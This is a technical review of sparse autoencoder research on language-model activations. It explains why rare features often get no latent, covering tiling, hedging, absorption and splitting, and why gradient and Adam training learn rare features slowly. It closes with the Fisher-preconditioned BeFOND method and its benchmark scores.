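A single feature of this kind can be enough, as in the simulation mentioned earlier, where 100 million latents captured only 3 million features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath set $s$ to 1.5 and gave only the most common feature a slowly falling loss. Each of the others was a single direction that needed one latent. When $\beta$ was small, the best allocation used almost 97 million latents to tile the most common feature.

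Without that feature, the dictionary would have reached rank 100 million. Stopping at rank 3 million makes the threshold frequency about 190 times as high.

### Why both cases look like an inverse law

It would be natural to take the inverse law in Claude 3 Sonnet as a sign that each latent there covers a different feature. But the model gives nearly the same law when tiling takes over. In the simulation, latents go to the surface until one more would save less than a latent for the next missing feature. The frequency of that next feature is the threshold, so the threshold falls roughly as

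$$N^{-(1+\beta)}$$

When $\beta$ is small, this is close to $1/N$, even though $s$ is 1.5.

The threshold falls near the inverse of dictionary size for a general reason that follows from the model, although the paper does not spell it out. At the best allocation, the threshold frequency is proportional to how much one more latent would reduce the total loss, which is the slope of the curve of loss against dictionary size $N$. If the loss that more latents can remove falls as $N^{-a}$, the slope, and so the threshold, falls as $N^{-(1+a)}$. This is close to $1/N$ when $a$ is small, meaning that the loss falls slowly as dictionaries grow. The argument holds whether the SAE uses the extra latents to find new features or to tile old ones.

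Measured values of $a$ are small. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an exponent of 0.181 for SAEs that OpenAI trained on one layer of GPT-4. If the Claude SAEs behaved similarly, an 11-fold increase in alive latents would lower the threshold about 17-fold. The difference between 11 and 17 is small enough to go unnoticed in curves that only roughly coincide.

This makes the near-inverse law less surprising, but also less informative. An exponent of 0.181 could mean that feature frequencies have $s = 1.18$ and each latent covers a new feature. It could equally mean that $\beta = 0.18$ and most latents tile a few common surfaces. The threshold would move at the same rate in both cases, but the number of features found would differ greatly.

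### Are real SAEs tiling?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath raised an objection to their own worry. The points on their circle and hollow spheres were all the same distance from the centre, but real features vary in strength. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction along each axis. This happened with both plain and JumpReLU SAEs.

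The form of the encoder suggests why. A latent that covers a short arc needs a negative offset to stop it from firing elsewhere, and the right offset depends on the distance from the centre. For example, a latent that fires within 15 degrees of its own direction at distance 1 will, with the same offset, fire within 61 degrees at distance 2 and never fire at distance 0.5. Narrow latents that work at one distance therefore fail at others.

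If real feature manifolds vary in strength like this, tiling may not be a serious problem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath considered this probably the strongest argument against the concern about tiling. They left open which case applies to real SAEs because they didn't know the true frequencies of features or the true shapes of their manifolds.

Their estimates of $s$ did not settle whether tiling takes over. They treated the Gemma Scope slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 as rough values of $s - 1$, which would easily allow tiling. But by their own formula, these slopes are values of $s$ itself. Values below 1 would prevent tiling from taking over if each latent matched one feature. However, tiling would itself break that match, so the slopes can't rule it out.

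Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also looked for direct signs of tiling. If thousands of latents cover one low-dimensional surface, many decoder directions should be almost identical to their nearest neighbours. They found few such directions in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, that neighbour was always dead. A larger share of latents had very close neighbours in an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, but these may just be duplicates.

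Zaher and colleagues provide some evidence that geometry affects how SAEs scale. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs to estimate how fast the reconstruction error falls with dictionary size in each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the larger model, one measure of how curved a layer's activations are accounted for 93% of the variation in this rate between layers. They also trained SAEs on artificial surfaces and found that the error fell more slowly when the surface had more dimensions.

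These results are hard to explain if loss depends only on feature frequencies, unless those frequencies also vary with curvature from layer to layer. But Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of all the activations in a layer together, not of single features, and they did not count the features each SAE found. For most layers, they compared only two dictionary sizes.

A more relevant study is by Bhalla and colleagues, who trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to rebuild known manifolds. The SAEs used considerably more latents than the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Many latents responded to overlapping parts of the same manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

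Real SAEs use more latents on manifolds than the experiments with varying strength suggest. But for tiling to crowd out rare features, the number of latents per manifold would have to keep growing as dictionaries get larger. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of only two sizes, one twice the other, and reported their counts as an average over the SAEs.

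## What happens to a concept that has no latent of its own?

If a network has a feature for a small town but an SAE trained on the network has no latent for it, the feature is still part of the activation whenever the town comes up. Broader latents may reconstruct some of the feature, and a latent for something related may have a little of it mixed in. The rest goes into the reconstruction error.

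### Combinations of broader latents

Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a reconstruction can contain a concept even if no latent is dedicated to it. In their example, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Buffalo technically fits both descriptions too, so such a combination may narrow down the subject of a text without singling out one concept.

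How well a combination of broader latents can reconstruct a concept depends on how the network represents that concept. If the activation for New York City is the sum of the two broader directions, their latents can reconstruct it fully. If the network also has a separate direction for the city, the reconstruction will leave that direction out.

Specific latents often share part of their direction with broader ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, an anonymous conference submission, describes "meta-SAEs", which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts tended to resemble latents from smaller SAEs. A smaller SAE without an Einstein latent could therefore rebuild some of the Einstein direction from the latents it has.

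### Hedging

An SAE can also lower its error by mixing a little of a missing feature into a latent for something else. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave this effect its name and reproduced it in SAEs with a single latent. Their artificial activations contained two perpendicular features, A and B. In one experiment, B occurred only with A, on a fifth of the tokens that contained A. The latent's direction then contained about a quarter as much of B as of A.

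Squared error explains this. Suppose that the latent always fires at the same strength and represents only A. B is present on a fifth of the latent's tokens, and the SAE misses it completely there, for a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.2. If the latent's direction also includes 0.2 of B, the error falls to 0.8² = 0.64 where B is present. Where B is absent, the error rises to 0.2² = 0.04, because the SAE adds some B that isn't there. The average falls to 0.16. The trained latent contained slightly more of B than this, probably because it could also fire more strongly when both features were present.

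Hedging preserves very little of a rare feature. If a fraction $q$ of the latent's tokens contain the missing feature, the best amount of the feature's direction to mix into the latent is $q$, which removes only a fraction $q$ of the error. If a street comes up in one in a thousand mentions of London, the London latent would include a thousandth of the street's direction, too little to tell whether a text is about the street. The London latent may also collect traces of many such features, which make it a less accurate detector of London.

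Hedging can also occur when two features, A and B, merely tend to occur together. In that case, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented it, because mixing in B made the latent fire more often. When A and B were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative amount of B, and a stronger penalty did not help.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents took over, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new ones. They shifted by more than chance in dictionaries of every size tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents or fewer. Part of this trend may come from averaging the measure over all the old latents, since 64 new latents are a smaller proportional change to a larger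 dictionary.

### The reconstruction error

If a missing feature occurs independently of the features that have latents, mixing it into one of those latents gains nothing. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a feature B that was independent of feature A and occurred on 20% of tokens. The latent represented A cleanly, while the SAE's constant vector $\mathbf{b}$ contained 0.2 of B, matching B's frequency. Because $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every token, it cannot indicate when B is present. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, $\mathbf{b}$ would contain a millionth of it, and nearly all the rest would go into the error.

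The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. That figure does not measure how many features were missing, because it also includes errors in reconstructing features that do have latents.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE, with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. This does little harm, since the two latents together cover the letter.

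Feature absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some tokens because a more specific latent already supplies its direction. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

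Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this contribution. They switched off individual latents and measured how well Gemma could still name the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part from that latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because training favours using few latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so separate latents for the word and its first letter would both have to fire every time it appears. If the two features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the L1 penalty counts a total activity of 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so absorption gives a lower loss.

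Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE learned each one correctly. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

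*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures absorption in a way that allows for splitting. It starts with the latent that best detects a token's first letter and adds others if they noticeably improve detection, as the capital and lower-case latents for L would. A token can count as a case of absorption only if these latents together supply less of the letter's direction than the activation contains.

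Splitting, absorption and hedging affect common and rare features differently:

| | When it happens | Common, general feature | Rare, specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The dictionary grows | Several narrower latents replace a single one | May gain a latent |
| Absorption | Both features have latents, and firing fewer of them lowers the loss | Its latent misses some occurrences | Its latent works but also contains the general direction |
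| Hedging | Two features are correlated, and only one has a latent | Its latent contains traces of other features | Has no latent, only a trace in another one |

### Does growth add rarer concepts or cut up common ones?

Enlarging a dictionary both splits existing latents and adds latents for concepts that had none. In the Claude dictionaries, one San Francisco latent became two and then eleven, which looks like a common concept being split. The earthquake latents were missing from the smallest dictionary, so they look like an addition. Templeton and colleagues did not report how often each kind of change occurred.

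*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a test called stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2, the smaller dictionary had 768 latents and the larger had 1,536. Latents from the larger dictionary that had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it. This is direct evidence that small dictionaries leave some information in the reconstruction error.

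Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations of broader features. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two firing at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can describe the same coloured shapes with only one firing at a time, but the larger dictionary represents nothing new.

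Combinations like this can take latents away from rare features. Suppose that coloured shapes occur on one token in 1,000 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. Moving from six latents to nine cuts the activity on those tokens from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the average loss by about 0.00006, or 0.00002 for each extra latent. Under the allocation model's simple assumptions, a latent for a new feature of frequency $p$ lowers the loss by $0.9p$. The three latents therefore lower the loss more by representing combinations than by representing features that occur less than once in about 46,000 tokens. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the threshold is about one in 500,000. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore make an SAE divide common concepts more finely instead of representing rarer ones.

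### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is a temporary stage and that large enough dictionaries recover both general and specific features. They assume every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. Under further assumptions, they prove that larger SAEs recover more of this list, starting with the most frequent features. They call this the recovery principle.

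The condition for recovery, given in words earlier, compares a feature's frequency with $T(N)$, the total frequency of everything beyond rank $N$:

$$T(N) = \sum_{j>N} p_j$$

An SAE with $N$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(N)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $N$. The result applies to SAEs that use the right number of active latents and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible squared error.

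The proof starts from the fact that such an SAE must rebuild most combinations of common features accurately if the remaining features are rare enough. Each combination spans a small region of activation space, and the proof shows that some group of latents must span nearly the same region. When combinations have only one feature in common, their regions share only that feature's direction, which identifies it. This step requires that any two features sometimes occur apart, because no SAE could use the data to tell them apart if they always occurred together. A second theorem allows for hierarchies, in which a specific feature never occurs without its general one.

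The guarantee is weak because $T(N)$ adds up a long tail of features. If frequencies fall as a power law with exponent $s$ above 1, and the list of features is very long, the total is about

$$T(N) \approx \frac{N\,p_N}{s-1}$$

A feature must therefore be roughly $CN/(s-1)$ times as common as the feature at rank $N$ for the guarantee to cover it. The number of guaranteed features grows as $N^{1-1/s}$, which gives the sixth root mentioned earlier at $s = 1.2$ and the square root at $s = 2$. The constant is an even bigger problem, because with eight features active at a time, the proof gives a $C$ above $10^{180}$. A much smaller constant may be valid, but the theorem as proved guarantees nothing for a dictionary of practical size unless nearly every feature fits in it.

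Peng and colleagues simulated 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. They measured how far down the frequency ranking an SAE could go while still recovering at least 90% of the features. The SAEs recovered a far larger share than the theorem guarantees. At an exponent of 1.6, about 94 to 96% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries had a counterpart in every larger one, judged by when they fired. That share dropped when the SAEs could use far fewer active latents than there were active features.

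### Tests on two embedding models

The main experiments used two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Each vector represents a whole text, so a concept's frequency is the share of texts that contain it, not the share of tokens. The results may therefore not carry over to the token activations inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues call a natural next test.

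A decoder direction counted as persistent if it had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. For three sizes of Gemini dictionary, the researchers also trained a second SAE of the same size from a different random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices in training.

| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with another seed, Gemini |
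|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

In the Gemini dictionaries, the number of persistent directions rose with dictionary size, from about 300 to 3,000 to 16,000, which fits the idea of a growing list of recovered features. But the share of directions that persisted was lowest at 32,768 latents, even though directions at that size needed matches in only two larger dictionaries, instead of five, to count as persistent.

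The last column helps explain why. At 32,768 latents, 54% of the directions reappeared when only the seed changed, so much of the failure to persist may reflect differences between training runs. At 512 latents, the seed hardly mattered, yet about 40% of the directions had no match in at least one larger dictionary. Many of these were probably mixtures of features that every small SAE learned and larger ones split up. If so, a latent can reappear across runs without corresponding to a single feature.

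One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents fired on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers film franchise. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, had separate latents for these meanings.

In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, frequency predicted persistence well. A randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time.

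Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different text collections. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE's dictionary had a match in another's. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Some of the collections shared texts, which probably raised the overlap. Even in pairs with no datasets in common, latents that fired often in both collections were more likely to have a match. So a concept that is rare in one collection may have a latent only in an SAE trained on another.

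### General latents that vanish and return

According to the theory, general features can disappear as a dictionary grows and come back when it grows further. Peng and colleagues explain this with features for pets, cats and dogs:

- With one latent available, the SAE learns mostly "pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in.
- With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent fires for both animals.
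- With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

Latents for words starting with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries. At 512 latents, one general latent detected 88 to 100% of the words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048, the general latent still detected the "ah" words but only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Those three groups each had their own latent instead. At 131,072, a general latent again detected at least 93% of the words in every group, and each group also had its own latent.

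The limit on active latents also changed with dictionary size. SAEs with up to 4,096 latents could use 32 at a time, while the two largest sizes could use 128. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the general latent no longer disappeared. Too tight a limit on active latents may therefore be the main cause of splitting here.

This is more optimistic than the conclusion of Chanin and colleagues that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is not enough to prevent absorption. Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how strongly features fire. Suppose a general feature has strength $u$ and a specific one has strength $v$. In full absorption, the specific latent contains both directions, so the general latent must supply only $u - v$. In the artificial data that Chanin and colleagues used, both strengths were always 1, so the general latent could stay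 inactive without causing reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues let $v$ exceed $u$. The general latent would then need a negative activation, which is impossible, so absorption causes errors.

Real features may lie between these cases. The evidence for absorption comes from language models, while the evidence that general latents return comes from text embeddings.

### Are rare latents found again with another seed?

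Song and colleagues measured how a latent's firing frequency affects whether it reappears with another random seed. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and paired latents from different runs by the similarity of their decoder directions.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
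| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

A similarity of 0.51 is low. A language model compared automated explanations of the paired latents and scored how well their meanings matched. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs below that averaged 4.1 or less. Many of the rarest latents therefore probably had no real counterpart in the other run.

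The effect of frequency also depends on dictionary size. Song and colleagues simulated 400,000 features in 50,000 groups, with group frequencies modelled on those of words. Frequency had only a weak effect on whether a latent reappeared in SAEs with 80 or 160 latents, but a strong effect in SAEs with 10,000. The researchers argue that a larger dictionary has enough latents to represent many common groups consistently, but still too few for rare groups. The simulation is extreme, since it packs the 400,000 features into 20 dimensions, but in the seed tests on Gemini, larger dictionaries also showed less agreement. A larger SAE may therefore capture rarer features while its rarest latents remain unreliable.

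In a smaller simulation, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten equal groups and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group that was twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. The allocation model predicts a stronger preference for common features. With perpendicular features, the best choice is to give all 80 latents to the most common group, which had 80 features. When group frequencies followed Zipf's law, the fitted curve gave that group only about 36. However, the simulated features overlapped heavily in 20 dimensions, so the model's assumptions did not hold.

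Runs can disagree with each other even when their latents are accurate. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, the dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. With twice as many latents as features, different runs learned different but similarly accurate versions of the same features.

That explanation is unlikely for the rarest latents in Pythia. The SAEs more probably had too few latents available or too few examples to learn from. They trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent that fires 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens would have fired about 50 to 1,200 times during training.

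## Why does gradient training learn rare features slowly?

If an SAE has a spare latent, using it for a rare feature lowers the loss, though by less than using it for a common feature would. The sparsity penalty doesn't cancel this gain, even for very rare features, because a latent adds to the penalty only when it fires. Training is slow to find this improvement because only tokens that contain the feature provide information about it.

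### A rare feature is still worth a latent

Take a feature of strength $a$ that occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and does not overlap with any other feature. Suppose that a latent fires with strength $f$ whenever the feature occurs and never otherwise, and that its decoder direction has length 1 and matches the feature's. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{loss without the latent} &= p\,a^2\\
\text{loss with the latent} &= p\,[(a-f)^2+\lambda f]\\
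\text{best strength } f &= a-\lambda/2\\
\text{saving} &= p\,[a^2-\lambda a+\lambda^2/4] = p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The allocation model used this result to rank features. The result also shows that the sign of the gain does not depend on $p$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the gain from a latent is $0.9p$. This is positive both for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens and for one that occurs once in 10 million, although it is ten thousand times smaller for the second.

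The same holds when the penalty is on the number of active latents instead of their strength, an option the model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* also includes. A latent then reduces the loss by $p\,(a^2-\lambda)$, and the sign of this quantity again depends only on $a$ and $\lambda$.

Real latents sometimes fire by mistake, so a latent for a rare feature lowers the loss only if it detects the feature very accurately. A mistaken firing of strength $f$ adds $f^2+\lambda f$ to the loss, slightly more than a correct firing of the same strength subtracts. If a latent for a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens also fires by mistake on one token in a million, it makes ten mistakes for every correct firing and raises the loss. The same error rate would hardly matter for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens.

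### The gradient contains a factor of p

Training changes a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of steepest increase. Suppose that the feature has direction $\mathbf{u}$ and strength 1, and that its latent fires with strength 1. Leaving out the penalty, the error on a token with the feature is $\lVert \mathbf{u}-\mathbf{d}\rVert^2$, and its gradient is $2(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{u})$. On every other token the latent is silent, so the gradient for $\mathbf{d}$ is zero. The average over all tokens is

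$$\nabla_{\mathbf{d}}\mathcal{L} = 2p\,(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{u})$$

Plain gradient descent subtracts this gradient, times a learning rate $\eta$, at every step. The remaining error $\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{u}$ is therefore multiplied by $1-2\eta p$ each time and takes about $0.35/(\eta p)$ steps to halve. If one feature is ten thousand times as rare as another, its latent takes ten thousand times as many steps to learn. The encoder has the same problem, since its weights for a latent also receive no gradient from tokens on which the latent is inactive.

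Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point. Once $\eta$ exceeds $1/p$ for any feature, each step overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and training diverges. The most common feature therefore sets the limit for all of them. If it occurs on one token in ten, $\eta$ must stay below 10. Even with $\eta$ near 10, a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens needs about 350,000 steps to halve its error.

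*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) includes a convergence proof that uses a step size proportional to $1/p$. A single step size can suit every feature because the proof assumes that all features are about equally common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that when feature frequencies differ, very common features dominate the reconstruction loss and very rare ones are hard to learn.

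The same effect appears in a simple classifier. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with random inputs and labels whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Plain gradient descent made less progress on the rare labels than Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

Imbalance alone does not make rare labels slow to learn. If all the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a classifier learns each one independently, and rare labels take no longer than common ones. This exception is unlikely to help an SAE, because all occurrences of a feature share a direction. Every occurrence of a common feature therefore helps train the same latent.

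### How many examples does a rare feature provide?

Suppose that an SAE trains on 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, which makes about 1.95 million batches.

| Feature frequency | Average appearances per batch | Appearances in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.1 | 8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.041 (one every 24 batches) | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00041 (one every 2,400 batches) | 800 |

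If a feature has a frequency of one in 10 million, its latent gets a useful gradient in only one batch out of about 2,400. The latent also has only 800 examples to learn from.

Each example is also noisy, because the activation contains other features that the SAE has not fully reconstructed. Averaging over $n$ independent examples reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 28 for 800 examples and 2,800 for 8 million. The number of independent examples may be lower than the total, since many mentions of a rare concept can come from the same few documents. A better optimiser can use the available examples more efficiently, but it can't increase their number.

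### What Adam does between appearances

Most SAE training uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square. With the usual settings, each batch updates them as follows:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

The parameter then moves by $\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$ against the gradient, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives parameters with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get.

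Suppose the latent for the feature that appears once in 2,400 batches never fires by mistake. When the feature appears, $m$ jumps to $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ to about $0.03g$, so the first step is about $3\eta$. The average $m$ then shrinks by a tenth per batch, so the latent keeps moving for about 20 more batches even though the feature is absent, for a total movement of about $30\eta$. It then stays still until the feature appears again. By then $m$ has vanished and $v$ has lost more than 90% of its value, so the process starts almost from scratch.

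A feature that appears in nearly every batch can move its latent by about $\eta$ per batch as long as its gradient keeps pointing the same way. Over the same period, that latent moves about $2{,}400\eta$, 80 times as far as the rare feature's latent. Adam therefore reduces a 10,000-fold difference in frequency to about an 80-fold difference in movement.

This help has a limit because $v$ mostly reflects the last thousand batches. If a feature appears once in 100 batches, each appearance moves its latent by about $10\eta$. The movement per appearance is larger for rarer features, but it levels off at about $32\eta$, roughly three times as much, for features that appear less than once in several thousand batches. Below that frequency, the distance a latent moves during training is again proportional to how often its feature appears.

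Larger steps also bring more noise. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.0003 for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. A movement of $30\eta$ then changes each entry of a decoder direction by 0.009. For a direction of length 1, the whole vector moves by about 0.43. A single example can therefore turn a rare latent a long way, including towards whatever else the token contained. A lower learning rate would average over more examples, but the latent would also learn more slowly.

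In a real SAE, the latent may also fire on unrelated tokens between the feature's appearances. Those firings keep $v$ high, so the feature produces smaller steps when it next appears.

### How large is the gap between common and rare features?

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues proved how much a spread in frequencies slows down learning of the decoder. They studied latents that are either on or off and held their activity fixed while the decoder learned. Write $\mathbf{D}$ for the matrix of decoder directions and $\mathbf{D}^*$ for the best one. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be the matrix whose entry for latents $i$ and $j$ gives how often both are on. Its diagonal entries are the firing frequencies $p_i$. In the limit of very small steps, the decoder follows

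$$\text{plain gradient:}\quad \dot{\mathbf{D}} = -\eta\,(\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{D}^*)\,\mathbf{E}$$

$$\text{Fisher-preconditioned gradient:}\quad \dot{\mathbf{D}} = -\eta\,(\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{D}^*)$$

where $\dot{\mathbf{D}}$ is the rate of change. If the latents never overlapped in time, $\mathbf{E}$ would contain only the frequencies, and each latent's error would shrink at a rate proportional to its own $p$. When latents fire together, the rates are the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{E}$, which spread at least as widely as the frequencies. The slowest direction therefore takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent $s$ over $N$ latents, this ratio is $N^s$.

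Fisher preconditioning removes the factor $\mathbf{E}$. The Fisher information matrix measures how much small parameter changes affect the model's predictions. Changing the direction of a rare latent has little effect on the average prediction, so the method takes a larger step for that latent. For an isolated latent, this amounts to dividing the gradient by $p$, so every latent learns at the same rate.

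Adam falls between the two. It divides a latent's gradient, which is proportional to $p$, by the square root of the average squared gradient. That average is also proportional to $p$, so the update is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, and the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of at least $N^{s/2}$.

| Frequencies | Plain gradient, at least | Idealised Adam, at least | Matched Fisher preconditioning |
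|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSAEBench, from 40% to 1 in 2,000 | 800 | 28 | 1 |
| Zipf's law, 1 million latents | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| Zipf's law, 12 million latents | 12 million | 3,500 | 1 |

The perfect score for Fisher preconditioning rests on strong assumptions. The SAE must already identify correctly which latents are on, although an SAE that has not learned a feature's direction often gets that feature's activity wrong too. The Fisher matrix must also match the latents' real activity in the batch, including how often each pair fires together. Vafaii and colleagues show that if the two agree to within 10%, a suitable measure of the error still shrinks at 90% of the ideal rate or better. The result for Adam assumes independent latents and holds the running average $v$ at its expected value for the best decoder, so it leaves out the bursts and pauses described above.

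The theorem also concerns learning from one batch at a time. If a feature has a frequency of one in 10 million, only about one batch in 2,400 contains it, and $\mathbf{D}^*$ for the other batches holds no information about it. Preconditioning amplifies both the signal and the noise in a rare latent's gradient, so the latent still needs many examples to learn an accurate direction.

### BeFOND

Vafaii and colleagues built BeFOND, a dictionary-learning method based on Fisher preconditioning. It changes both how the decoder learns and how the method determines which latents are on.

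An ordinary SAE encoder uses a single pass to determine which latents are on, computing one fixed weighted sum of the activation for each latent. BeFOND has no encoder. It starts with a prior probability for each latent, based on how often that latent is on, and then revises all the probabilities over several rounds. A latent's probability rises if the activation points along its direction. It falls if other probable latents with overlapping directions already account for the evidence, an effect called explaining away.

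In an example from Vafaii and colleagues, a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. When the roof gives no evidence either way, each cause has a probability of 29%. A wet roof points to rain, so the exact probability of the sprinkler drops to 3%, even though the lawn is just as wet. BeFOND's estimate for the sprinkler drops from 23% to 2%, while the estimate from the best encoder with one fixed sum per cause drops only from 14% to 6%. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, when directions overlap, no such encoder can give the exact probabilities for every input. The proof covers plain and JumpReLU SAEs, but not TopK, where each latent's firing depends on all the others.

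This matters especially for rare features because their latents can tolerate so few mistakes. BeFOND's prior accounts for rarity by requiring more evidence before a latent counts as more likely on than off. The required evidence grows with $\ln((1-p)/p)$, where $p$ is the feature's frequency. This value is 6.9 for a frequency of one in 1,000 and 16.1 for one in 10 million, so a feature that is ten thousand times as rare needs a little more than twice as much evidence.

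Once BeFOND has settled on the probabilities, it holds them fixed and updates the decoder with the preconditioned gradient.

### Results on rare artificial features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with 16,384 known features, and gave every method 16,384 latents. They scored each method's feature detection by F1, averaged over all features and over the rarest quarter. The table gives averages over three runs.

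| Method | F1, rarest quarter | F1, all features |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 0.970 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | 0.783 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | 0.726 | 0.848 |
| Plain SAE with L1 penalty | 0.524 | 0.641 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.405 | 0.546 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.445 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.326 |

Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones did not. Like BeFOND, mean-field inference revises its estimates over several rounds, but it learns the decoder with Adam. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

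BeFOND clearly leads on the rarest features, scoring almost as high there as it does overall. But the ordinary SAEs in the table had no special tuning for this task. The best of them reached 0.846 on the rarest quarter of features after changes to the recipe, including measures to prevent or revive inactive latents.

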